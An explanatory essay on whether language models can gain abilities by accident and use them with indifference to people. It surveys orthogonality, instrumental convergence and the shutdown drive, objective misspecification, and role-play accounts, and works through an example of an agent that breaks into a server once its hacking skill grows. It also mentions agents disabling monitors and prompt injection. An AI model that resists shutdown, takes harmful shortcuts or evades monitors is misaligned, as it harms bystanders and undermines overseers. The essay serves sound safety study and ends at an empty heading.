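# Could a large language model gain abilities by accident and use them without regard for people?

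## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers trained them on huge collections of writing, and people use them to translate, write software, look things up and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

A worry has grown up alongside the technology: that a model could gain an ability by accident and then use it without regard for the people it affects. The worry is not purely hypothetical, since by August 2026 models had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. But it packs three statements into one:

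1. Training gave the model an ability that nobody was aiming at.
2. The model uses that ability although nobody asked it to.
3. In using it, the model gives no weight to the people affected.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions, and a user discovers that it can also turn a recipe into rhyming verse. Writing verse is then an untargeted ability, meaning one that training produced although nobody trained for it. Researchers use the stronger term "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. The model writes verse only when somebody asks, and this harms nobody.

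A model can also use an ability unasked without having gained it by accident. For example, a couple ask a model to proofread their wedding invitation, and it corrects the spelling and then points out that the date they have chosen is not a Saturday. If the developer had trained the model to handle dates, that ability is not accidental, and the couple are probably glad to be told.

An example of the third statement comes from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing harmful AI agents back to the people who run them. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A company uses an agent to monitor prices, but a misconfiguration causes it to send millions of queries an hour to another firm's service, which slows the service for everyone else. Suppose the service sends back warnings that it is overloaded and the agent carries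 on. The agent is doing the job its owner gave it, using skills its developer meant it to have, without regard for the other users.

The worry requires all three statements to be true, so evidence for one of them is easy to overrate. A long list of surprising abilities does not show that a model uses any of them unprompted. And a model that acts without regard for bystanders may be using a skill that its developer trained deliberately.

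### How developers make and run a language model

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, the model works through trillions of tokens and tries to predict each one from those before it. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes upwards as a sum over all positions i in the text:

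L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that actually came next, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and P is the probability the model gave to uᵢ. Θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model may have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them. A token adds about −0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about −4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the sum towards zero.

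The formula has no term for grammar, chemistry or tact. But a program that has learned some chemistry will predict a chemistry text better than one that hasn't, so training a program to predict text can teach it chemistry even if nobody set that as a goal.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers usually begin by training the model on worked examples of what they want, such as good answers to questions. Then they use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score may come from human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and its ratings serve as the scores. Developers rely on this stage to curb hate speech and other offensive output, and some govern the model with a written set of principles, known as a constitution. For mathematics and programming,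 the score can come from an automatic checker instead. The model attempts a problem several times, the checker scores each attempt +1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and training shifts the model towards the better attempts. These scores reflect effects on other people only if someone has written the checker to measure them.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it matters to the dispute because it sometimes gives a clue to why a model acted as it did.

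Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. Its information about a particular conversation comes from the text in its context window, the stretch of preceding tokens it can take in at one time. If a user puts a few examples of a new task into the window, the model will often follow the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. This does not change the parameters, so the model loses what it learned once the examples leave the window. For anything to last longer, software has to save it and put it into a later window, or the developer has to train the model again.

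Such a model is turned into an agent largely by adding software, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. In the price-monitoring case, it would work roughly like this. The harness fills the window with the owner's instruction and a list of tools, one of which fetches data from other firms' services. The model writes a line requesting a particular price. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the window. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop.

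The loop can run without a person approving each step. An agent can therefore send a bad request before anyone checks it, while a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until someone reads it and acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives this difference as the main reason why agents' failures can do more damage than failures of systems that only produce text.

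### Ability, propensity and opportunity

The same assessment lists three factors that would all be needed for AI systems to escape human control: the systems have the necessary capabilities, they have a tendency to use them harmfully, and people deploy the systems where such use is possible. Distinguishing these factors is just as useful for smaller harms.

An ability, which most of the literature calls a capability, is what a model can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it to. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research. They look for capabilities under ideal conditions, with skilled prompting and ample resources, and for propensities under the conditions of real use.

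*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a gamble to show how ability differs from propensity. Suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the offers are worth $10, $15 and $5. Working that out takes ability, and more ability never hurts. But a model that can do the sum may still be so cautious that it takes the $10, or so drawn to risk that it takes the 1% chance. The paper therefore models success as rising steadily with ability. For a propensity, it defines an ideal band and treats too little or too much as leading to failure.

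Regard for people is a propensity, and a model can plausibly have too much of it as well as too little. A model that gives no weight to harm is dangerous, but one that gives harm unlimited weight will refuse ordinary requests, such as a cook asking how to sharpen a knife.

Opportunity lies outside the model. Stix and colleagues divide much of it into affordances, the means of affecting the world that are within a system's reach, and permissions, its authorisation to use them. However well an agent writes, it cannot send email without a connection to a mail server, and even with one it may need a person's approval first. The stakes also vary with the deployment. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that transliterates old documents in a military archive with one used in a targeting system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as what a system can do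 in a given deployment minus the power of developers, institutions and governments to watch it and stop it. The paper concedes that nobody can compute the gap at present, because no common scale exists for the two quantities. By this definition, though, a very able system can stay manageable if people's power to control it keeps up with its abilities.

A model that has never broken into anybody's computer may lack the ability, the inclination or the opportunity (it may never have had a network connection, for example), and its record alone cannot show which. A single break-in shows that the model had both the ability and the opportunity, and that it will do such a thing at least sometimes. Testing narrows the possibilities, but according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot generally rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour,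 and developers and users often discover unexpected ones only after release.

People who argue that the worry is justified make a claim about ability and propensity, that training can increase what a model can do without increasing its concern for people at the same rate. Those who reply that models have no lasting goals dispute only propensity, and can accept that the abilities are real and surprising. Those who point to the deployment setting are arguing about opportunity, and can accept much of what others claim about ability and propensity.

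### Indifference, malice and misuse

Indifference means giving no weight, or too little, to harm done to people, without wishing them harm. This definition concerns conduct and doesn't assume that a model can have feelings. A researcher can test for indifference by making a course of action more harmful to bystanders, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model becomes less likely to take it. If it doesn't, the model is indifferent to that harm.

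A similar test would distinguish malice from indifference. Suppose the price-monitoring agent could collect the same prices just as easily by a second route that doesn't disturb the other users. A malicious agent would avoid that route because it wants to disturb them. An indifferent agent would have no preference, and a considerate one would take the second route even if it were somewhat slower. The worry about accidental abilities concerns indifference, so showing that language models bear nobody ill will, which few people doubt, does little to address it.

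In misuse, a person intends the harm. A fraudster who has a model write a thousand convincing letters has supplied the aim, so the case doesn't involve anything the model does unasked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, an outsider can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page for its owner starts sending the owner's data elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* classifies this attack as unintentional harm because its categories depend on what the agent's owner intended. For the present question, the attack counts as misuse because somebody asked for the harm.

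Ignorance is harder to separate from indifference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misalignment, in which a system does what it knows its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. Indifference does not fit neatly into either category. Suppose a price-monitoring agent overloads a service with queries. If nothing in its context window shows the overload, it has made a mistake. If the window contains clear warnings and the agent mentions them in its chain of thought before sending another million queries, "mistake" is too generous a description. Yet Google DeepMind's label for what drives misalignment, "The AI is an adversary", does not fit either, because the agent is not working against anybody. Many real cases probably fall between these two examples, with the information present but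 no clear evidence of how the model used it, if at all.

### The replies and the points in dispute

One reply to the worry is that a language model has no goal that lasts across separate runs and prompts, so it has nothing of its own to put ahead of people. The other is that permissions, monitors and human approvals limit what a deployed model does, whatever its abilities and tendencies.

The word "goal" needs some care in the first of these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and treats goal-directedness as one of three properties that an AI system must have to pose the dangers the paper describes. But that preference may last only as long as the game. Similarly, an agent can pursue its owner's task persistently during one run and carry nothing over to the next. The two sides draw opposite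 conclusions from this.

They disagree on three points. The first is whether models gain abilities by accident, which depends largely on what "accident" means. A developer who trains a model on a large share of the internet expects it to learn many things nobody specifically aimed for. Only unexpected abilities are likely to catch the people in charge unprepared.

The next question is whether a model must have a goal of its own to disregard people. If it must, and models have no such goals, the first reply answers most of the worry. But if an hour-long task from a user is enough, the danger remains even if that reply is entirely correct about lasting goals.

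The last point is whether training leaves models indifferent to people or teaches them to care. Post-training can encourage both, since the same model may learn from human ratings to be considerate and from an automatic checker that only finishing the task counts. Experiments are needed to show which lesson prevails when the two conflict.

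## The case that ability can grow without concern for people

The main argument for the worry is older than ChatGPT. Its authors worked most of it out between 2006 and 2014, when they had to imagine the machines they were writing about. Applied to a trained model, it has four premises:

1. Training rewards a system for performing well.
2. Performing well on many different tasks takes general abilities, such as planning, so training builds those abilities.
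3. An ability does not fix the ends it serves.
4. To a capable planner, harmful means will often look attractive unless harm counts against them.

If all four hold, a developer can make a model more capable without making it more considerate, and each gain in ability would let more harmful plans succeed.

Few people dispute the first two premises. A checker that tests whether a program works will reward skill at programming, and a model that has learned to plan one kind of task can often plan another. Critics mostly dispute the third and fourth, or accept them for hypothetical machines but doubt that we can infer much from them about a model that learned from human writing.

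### Intelligence does not guarantee kindness

Most writers call the third premise the orthogonality thesis, the name the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this definition, an agent could be a brilliant planner whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

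Bostrom argues that intelligence alone would not ensure that an agent discovers that hurting people is wrong and therefore stops. His first reason comes from David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. Bostrom's thesis holds even if Hume was mistaken, because an agent might have a moral belief that motivates it but a stronger desire that opposes it, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form the moral belief at all.

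Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This may be irrational, but he could still plan well, for example by scheduling all his dental surgery for Tuesdays.

In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to what is logically possible and adds that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might still be hard in practice. So the thesis counters the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't establish how likely a given model is to be kind. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom comes closer to estimating likelihood when he judges that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That judgement is less convincing today than the thesis, because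 developers now begin with a program that imitates human writing, and nobody has shown that it is easier to turn such a program into a single-minded calculator than into something that resembles a considerate person.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection, that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find orthogonality plausible for the narrow skill of finding means to given ends. They think the prediction that machines will escape human control requires a broader intelligence, and an agent with that might also question its ends. This is a fair challenge to predictions about superintelligence, but it is weaker against the fourth premise, because a skilled planner can do damage without reflecting on its goals. Müller and Cannon also accept that badly designed AI of the narrow kind could cause serious harm.

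*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls stories about machines that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Language models make this objection more persuasive than it was in 2012. A model learns how people can be deceived from novels and letters that also describe how deceived people feel, so it is hard to see how it could learn one without the other.

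But the third premise requires only that ability can rise faster than concern for people, not that the two are entirely separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the argument, says in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (published as a book chapter in 2008) that dividing a mind into capability and motive is useful but "anthropomorphic". Even some sceptics accept the modest version. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found much of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

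### Why harmful means can look attractive

An agent that could hurt people might still have no reason to. Yudkowsky calls it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake to assume that an agent will do something because it can. His example is the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He finds the same fallacy in the claim that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could, when no one gives a reason why it would want to.

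The fourth premise is meant to supply the reason. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, starts with a robot built to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies drives and says any sufficiently advanced system will have them unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, briefly gives the reasoning for one of these drives. A robot with the goal of playing good chess plays none while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

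Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims because those aims help with almost any final goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an aim can be useful for a wide range of goals without anyone feeling an urge to pursue it, as with filing a tax return.

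On this view, people get hurt because they are in the way or have something useful. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone, quotes Yudkowsky's line that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The line continues that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. Taking people's atoms is a distant concern for a language model that monitors prices, but other people's server capacity, passwords and attention are also useful for many tasks, and an agent can already reach them.

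Bostrom also argues that an agent that wants only digits of pi may cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more digits. If harming them would later get it more, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

A chess program seems to be a poor example of this. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. This is true of chess programs, because they compare moves on a board and disabling the off switch is not a move. The objection is weaker for a language-model agent, because its instructions and possible actions are both in ordinary language and computer code, so it can write a command to turn off the monitor. That difference does not show whether a language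 model has goals in the sense Omohundro's argument requires.

### What an objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) put the fourth premise mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the quantities it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Russell compares the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

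Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L features of the world, but a designer includes only J of them (J < L) in the system's objective. All the features draw on limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every feature the designer left out of the score will be at its minimum. If one of these features were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a feature that counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

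That outcome might not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for a serious loss. Roughly, it applies when no feasible gain in one feature can make up for an unlimited fall in another. Then, for any given level of well-being, full optimisation leaves people below it if the floor for an omitted feature is low enough.

The paper's example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Each is measured as a number, and total value is the sum of the four. No number can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and quality, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for diversity and well-being, a total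 of about 14.1. In the paper's illustration, total value rises for a while before it levels off and falls, so early results could mislead the designers.

The theorems depend on the strong assumption that the system is connected to what people value only through its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thus assume indifference and calculate the resulting harm. A language model, however, has already been trained on a great deal of human writing before it is given a task, so it may interpret "find the cheapest supplier" as excluding burglary without being told. Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can end up better off if designers can revise the objective at regular intervals.

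Not every objective pushes a system to extremes, either. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim is likely to be true when a system must make some quantity as large as possible, but is less obvious when a plausible value will do. An agent that must update its prices once a day has much less reason to flood a competitor's service than one that must keep them as fresh as possible. Bostrom had already considered limited goals and doubted that they were safe. An agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking the count. He adds that this happens only if further checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, so even a modest penalty for using other people's resources would stop it.

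An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose score gives a little credit to something its designer valued only as a step towards the real goal. In the example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can collect more. The step gives only M/20, but gives it continuously. This small error in the score is enough to make an agent that maximises its average reward stay at the step forever and never reach the real goal.

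### A regard for people that stays the same while ability grows

In the arguments so far, harm either counts or doesn't. A post-trained model probably gives it some weight, so an agent that cares a fixed amount is more realistic. The following invented example shows what can happen to such an agent.

A company asks its agent to obtain a dataset by tonight. Under Plan A, the agent writes to the owner and asks for permission, which has a 30% chance of working in time and harms nobody. Under Plan B, it breaks into the owner's server. This has a 55% chance of working and does 5 units of harm. The agent scores each plan by this formula and picks the higher score:

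score = P − λH

P is the chance of success, H is the harm, and λ (lambda) is the weight the agent gives to harm. Suppose λ is 0.08 and the agent then learns to find security holes, which raises Plan B's chance of success to 95% and changes nothing else.

| Plan | Chance of success | Harm | Score at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask permission | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B: break in, before the new skill | 0.55 | 5 | 0.15 |
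| B: break in, after the new skill | 0.95 | 5 | 0.55 |

After learning the skill, the agent breaks in instead of asking permission as it used to, though it cares about the owner exactly as much as before.

The two plans tie when λ equals the difference in their chances of success divided by the harm. Before the agent gains the new skill, they tie at λ = (0.55 − 0.30) / 5 = 0.05, so any agent with a λ above 0.05 would ask permission. Afterwards, they tie at λ = (0.95 − 0.30) / 5 = 0.13. Every agent with a λ between 0.05 and 0.13 therefore switches from asking permission to the harmful plan, even though its regard for people has not changed.

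Before the new skill arrives, an agent with a λ of 0.08 and an agent with a λ of 0.20 both ask permission. A tester who sees only their choices can't tell which of them will break in later.

The example also shows that the argument could fail if an agent has enough regard for people. No plan can have more than a 100% chance of success, so with these plans the tie can never rise above 0.14, and an agent with a λ of 0.15 would ask permission however good it became at breaking in. Preventing smaller harms takes a higher λ. If the break-in did 1 unit of harm, the tie after the agent gained the new skill would be at 0.65. So an agent might reliably refuse to do anything terrible and still do a lot of minor damage.

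New abilities may improve the harmless plan too. If the agent also became better at writing persuasive requests, and Plan A's chance of success rose to 60%, the λ at which the two plans tie would fall to 0.07, and the agent with a λ of 0.08 would go back to asking. In this example, growth in ability is dangerous only when it helps the harmful plan more than the harmless one.

Greater ability can also improve an agent's behaviour by helping it foresee harm. Suppose the agent, before it learned to find security holes, had recognised only 2 of the 5 units of harm. Plan B would have scored 0.55 − 0.16, or 0.39, and the agent would have broken in from the start. A more able agent that recognised all 5 would have behaved better. The argument also depends on λ staying roughly where it was. If training makes a model more considerate as it becomes more able, its concern for people may keep pace with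 its ability.

### Useful to an agent, but would it do it?

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

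He adds that even a tendency to seek power would not be enough for a catastrophe. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world. Predictions that AI will disempower humanity depend on agents pursuing power to that extreme, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal nor the mathematical arguments establish that they will. The mathematical arguments mostly build on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who aimed to show that most reward functions favour keeping one's options open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off. It argues that getting from convergence to catastrophe requires substantial extra assumptions, including some about when an agent's resistance would actually cause a catastrophe.

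Much of this criticism is persuasive, but it applies to a larger claim than the worry about accidental abilities. To expect a price-monitoring agent to overload somebody's server, we only need to believe that it sometimes picks the more effective plan when the harm is moderate, not that it would take over the world.

The bank robbery example does apply to smaller harms, and the worked example helps to show how. Thorstad's λ is high enough to keep him from robbing banks. He describes two ways an agent's λ could be too low. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives much less weight than it should to some forms of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that achievable progress on that goal outweighs the harm. The worked example is a small-scale version of rapid swamping, because the agent's concern wasn't reduced but the gain from breaking in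 grew large enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such agents, because language models understand moral instructions. He discusses Russell's scenario in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available, whether it would infect all living humans if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. The model answered no and gave the right reasons.

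This is evidence against the picture of a machine that takes its instructions perfectly literally, but it is weak evidence about how the model would act. The harm was stated in the question, which made refusal the obvious answer, and the model had nothing to gain by saying yes. In the example's terms, the answer shows that the model can recognise H. It gives little evidence about λ, which we could observe only when the model was halfway through a long task and a harmful shortcut was the easiest way to finish.

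Other philosophers dispute how strong the pull towards power is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow argues from decision theory that instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters claim. On his account, agents given random desires will lean towards certain choices but won't necessarily make them. *The Veto Variable* replies that Gallow still finds a bias towards protecting one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open. It also argues, without relying on randomly drawn goals, that people's power to override an agent is a disadvantage to that agent. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without knowing its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

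In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because options can't always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goal. For instance, a large budget and access to a hospital's records both give an agent power, and which gives more depends on its task. He concludes that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. No price-monitoring agent is in that position, so for ordinary deployments his argument supports the critics.

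These objections leave the fourth premise as a claim about tendencies of unknown strength. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, says the objections "change the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern. It therefore looks for convergent reasoning in the output of trained models. A second model rates each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such reasoning, with 0.5 as the threshold. This test measures what models write, so, like Thorstad's question, it can only hint at what they would do.

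### Counting possible goals

One way to estimate the chance that an AI will care about people is to ask what share of possible minds would. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, on which humans occupy a tiny circle and all biological life a slightly larger one. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. One could conclude that a powerful AI will almost certainly not have goals that include human welfare, since hardly any of the possible goals on such a map do.

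Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2024 essay. Their main example is how neural networks perform on data they have not seen. A large network can fit its training data in vastly more ways that fail on new data than ways that succeed. If counting these ways were a reliable guide, trained networks would nearly always fail on new data, but in practice they often do well. Training doesn't pick from the possibilities at random, so one can't predict the result from the number of bad ones without knowing which kind training favours.

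This seems decisive as a criticism of the bare count, and Yudkowsky's chapter partly supports it. He uses the map to argue against assuming that machines will resemble people, and warns readers against making claims about all possible minds, hostile or friendly. He says the task is to choose one particular mind whose good effects can be justified. A language model is a mind (or something like one) that developers have chosen from a small region of the map, close to human writing.

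A narrower argument remains after Belrose and Pope's criticism. If a considerate model and an indifferent one are both models that training might actually produce, and both would earn the same score on every training task, the score gives no reason to expect one over the other. Something else about training might, such as which model is easier to learn, but researchers would have to find that out. Belrose and Pope's criticism removes a reason to expect indifference, but it doesn't give a reason to expect concern.

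Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a model close to human values could still be dangerous. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that shares every human desire except the one for novelty. Once it could get exactly what it wanted, it would repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't think this outcome is plausible, since engineers skilled enough to come so close to human values could probably also stop the AI. They use it to show that caring about most of what matters may not be enough. However, the example requires an AI powerful enough to exclude people from the decision. While people can still object and retrain the model, they have a chance to add the missing value.

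### Whether abilities generalise further than concern

Soares made the most ambitious form of the argument in a 2022 essay. He predicted that a system's abilities would carry over to situations unlike those in its training better than its good behaviour would. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI would at some point become competent across many new domains at once and its apparent alignment would turn out to have been shallow.

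His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more genes, and it gave them appetites that helped them do so in their environment. Human intelligence later proved useful in fields unrelated to that environment, such as rocketry. But passing on genes did not become a general human aim, and even people who understand evolution well use contraception.

One plausible reason ability can grow without concern for people is that when an agent acts on a false belief, the resulting failure corrects it. A plan based on a mistake about how a lock works will fail in any building, but a plan that ignores the lock's owner can succeed. Practice in new situations therefore tends to improve an agent's understanding of locks, while its regard for owners improves only if somebody notices the harm and does something about it.

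Thorstad describes a similar case on a small scale, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. It was still good at finding keys in the new setting, but it no longer did what its trainers wanted. Thorstad points out that this agent was very simple. A language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and leave the chests shut. Thorstad also argues that such errors become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of settings.

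But that explanation is itself an ability, and Soares could accept that a model's understanding of morality generalises as well as its understanding of chemistry. His claim is about how much that understanding affects what the model does. The evolutionary analogy can't settle that, because it gives only one case in which an ability grew beyond the purpose it was selected for, and evolution had no developers who could examine the results and change the training.

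## The case that language models have no lasting goals

The arguments that ability can outgrow concern describe an agent that is after something, whether digits of pi or a dataset by tonight, and that hurts people on the way. Many people who know language models well think this is the wrong picture of them. They make three different claims:

1. A language model has no goals at all and only continues text.
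2. A language model plays characters, and any goals belong to the character, as ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor.
3. A language model can have a goal, but the prompt supplies it and it ends with the run.

If models only continue text, no argument that starts from an agent's aims applies to them. If they instead take their goals from the prompt, they lack only lasting goals, and an agent may still pursue an aim persistently for a whole afternoon.

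### Continuing text

The claim that models only continue text is based on pre-training, in which nothing that happens in the world after a prediction affects its score. While a chess program selects moves that are likely to lead to a win, a pre-trained model gives a word a high probability because it is likely to come next, whatever the reader then does.

In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a good one. Alexander argues that the model had at first been completing a text about a question rather than trying to answer it, and such a text can easily contain a poor answer. If the model had the goal of answering correctly, it would have given the better answer the first time, since it evidently could.

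Some philosophers reach a similar view by considering conversation. In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish points out that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and think our hearer may know it. He asks whether models also answer us for reasons or only produce text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

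Whether a language model's output expresses an intention matters less for safety than one might expect. Suppose an agent writes a command to delete a backup. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the command expresses no intention, but the software that runs the agent's commands still deletes the backup.

Other philosophers doubt that models only pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a model resembles a photocopier or printing press, whose output gets its meaning from what people wrote. They then raise the problem that models can apparently use new names for new things, and no human author could have given those names their meaning. One solution is to grant that models have beliefs and desires, and a theory called interpretationism makes this easier to accept. It holds that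 a system has a desire if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well, and a system can meet this standard without consciousness or much intelligence.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. They examine several philosophical theories of representation and argue that models meet key conditions of each. But a map represents a city without wanting anything, so an argument that models have desires must also rest on what they are disposed to do. For an interpretationist, at least, whether models have goals is therefore partly an empirical question. If we can predict a model's behaviour better by assuming that it has a goal, that is evidence against the claim that models have none.

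### Playing characters

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay *Simulators*. Janus notes that a GPT-type model does not seem to pursue any overall goal, yet the right prompt can make it behave as if it had one. Janus calls the model a simulator and the figures that appear in its text "simulacra". The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of a person with a plan and of a rock without sharing the person's plan.

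Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a related account in a 2023 article on role play, using the example of a game of twenty questions. A model replies that it has thought of an object, then answers yes or no until the user gives up. If the user has the model generate its final reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Unlike a person, who would have had one object in mind throughout, the model had not settled on any. It could still have played any of a range of characters, each with a different object in mind.

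If this is right, a model that writes "I don't want you to switch me off" may be no more committed to survival than it was to the object. The account also explains why the same parameters can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a scheming villain in the next, which would be hard to explain if the model had a single hidden goal.

The account has two weaknesses as reassurance. First, Janus offers it for models trained to predict text, and only insofar as training has produced a predictor, but reinforcement learning then rewards the model for finishing tasks. Second, post-training reduces the range of characters the model plays. As Alexander describes it, if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it starts to simulate good ones, until it only ever plays a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If a model plays the same character in nearly every conversation, that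 character's aims recur too.

Another, simpler reply, which Shanahan and his co-authors accept, is that a character with access to email and a bank account can do real damage. If the role includes self-preservation and the model can use tools, a person it harms gains little from learning that it was acting. The role-play account could still describe the model correctly, but that would not make people safe.

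### Borrowing a goal from the prompt

The claim that goals come from the prompt is the most cautious of the three and the hardest to refute. On this view, an agent told to monitor prices is, for practical purposes, trying to monitor prices, but the aim is in the context window, not in the parameters. If the owner replaces the instruction with its opposite, the model will pursue the opposite aim with the same parameters.

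If language models have no lasting goals, that weakens much of the older argument about AI seeking power. Bostrom's hypothetical machine could cooperate with people for years because it expected to calculate more digits of pi later. An agent whose goal ends at five o'clock has no reason to be patient. It has little use for money it can't spend by then, and no reason to care whether the developer retrains the model next month. A long deception would require each run of the model to work for later runs that may have entirely different instructions.

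The claim does not imply that an agent is harmless while it is working on a task. It also assumes that a model's aims come from its prompt and that an aim disappears when its prompt does. Researchers can test both assumptions.

### How hard models try

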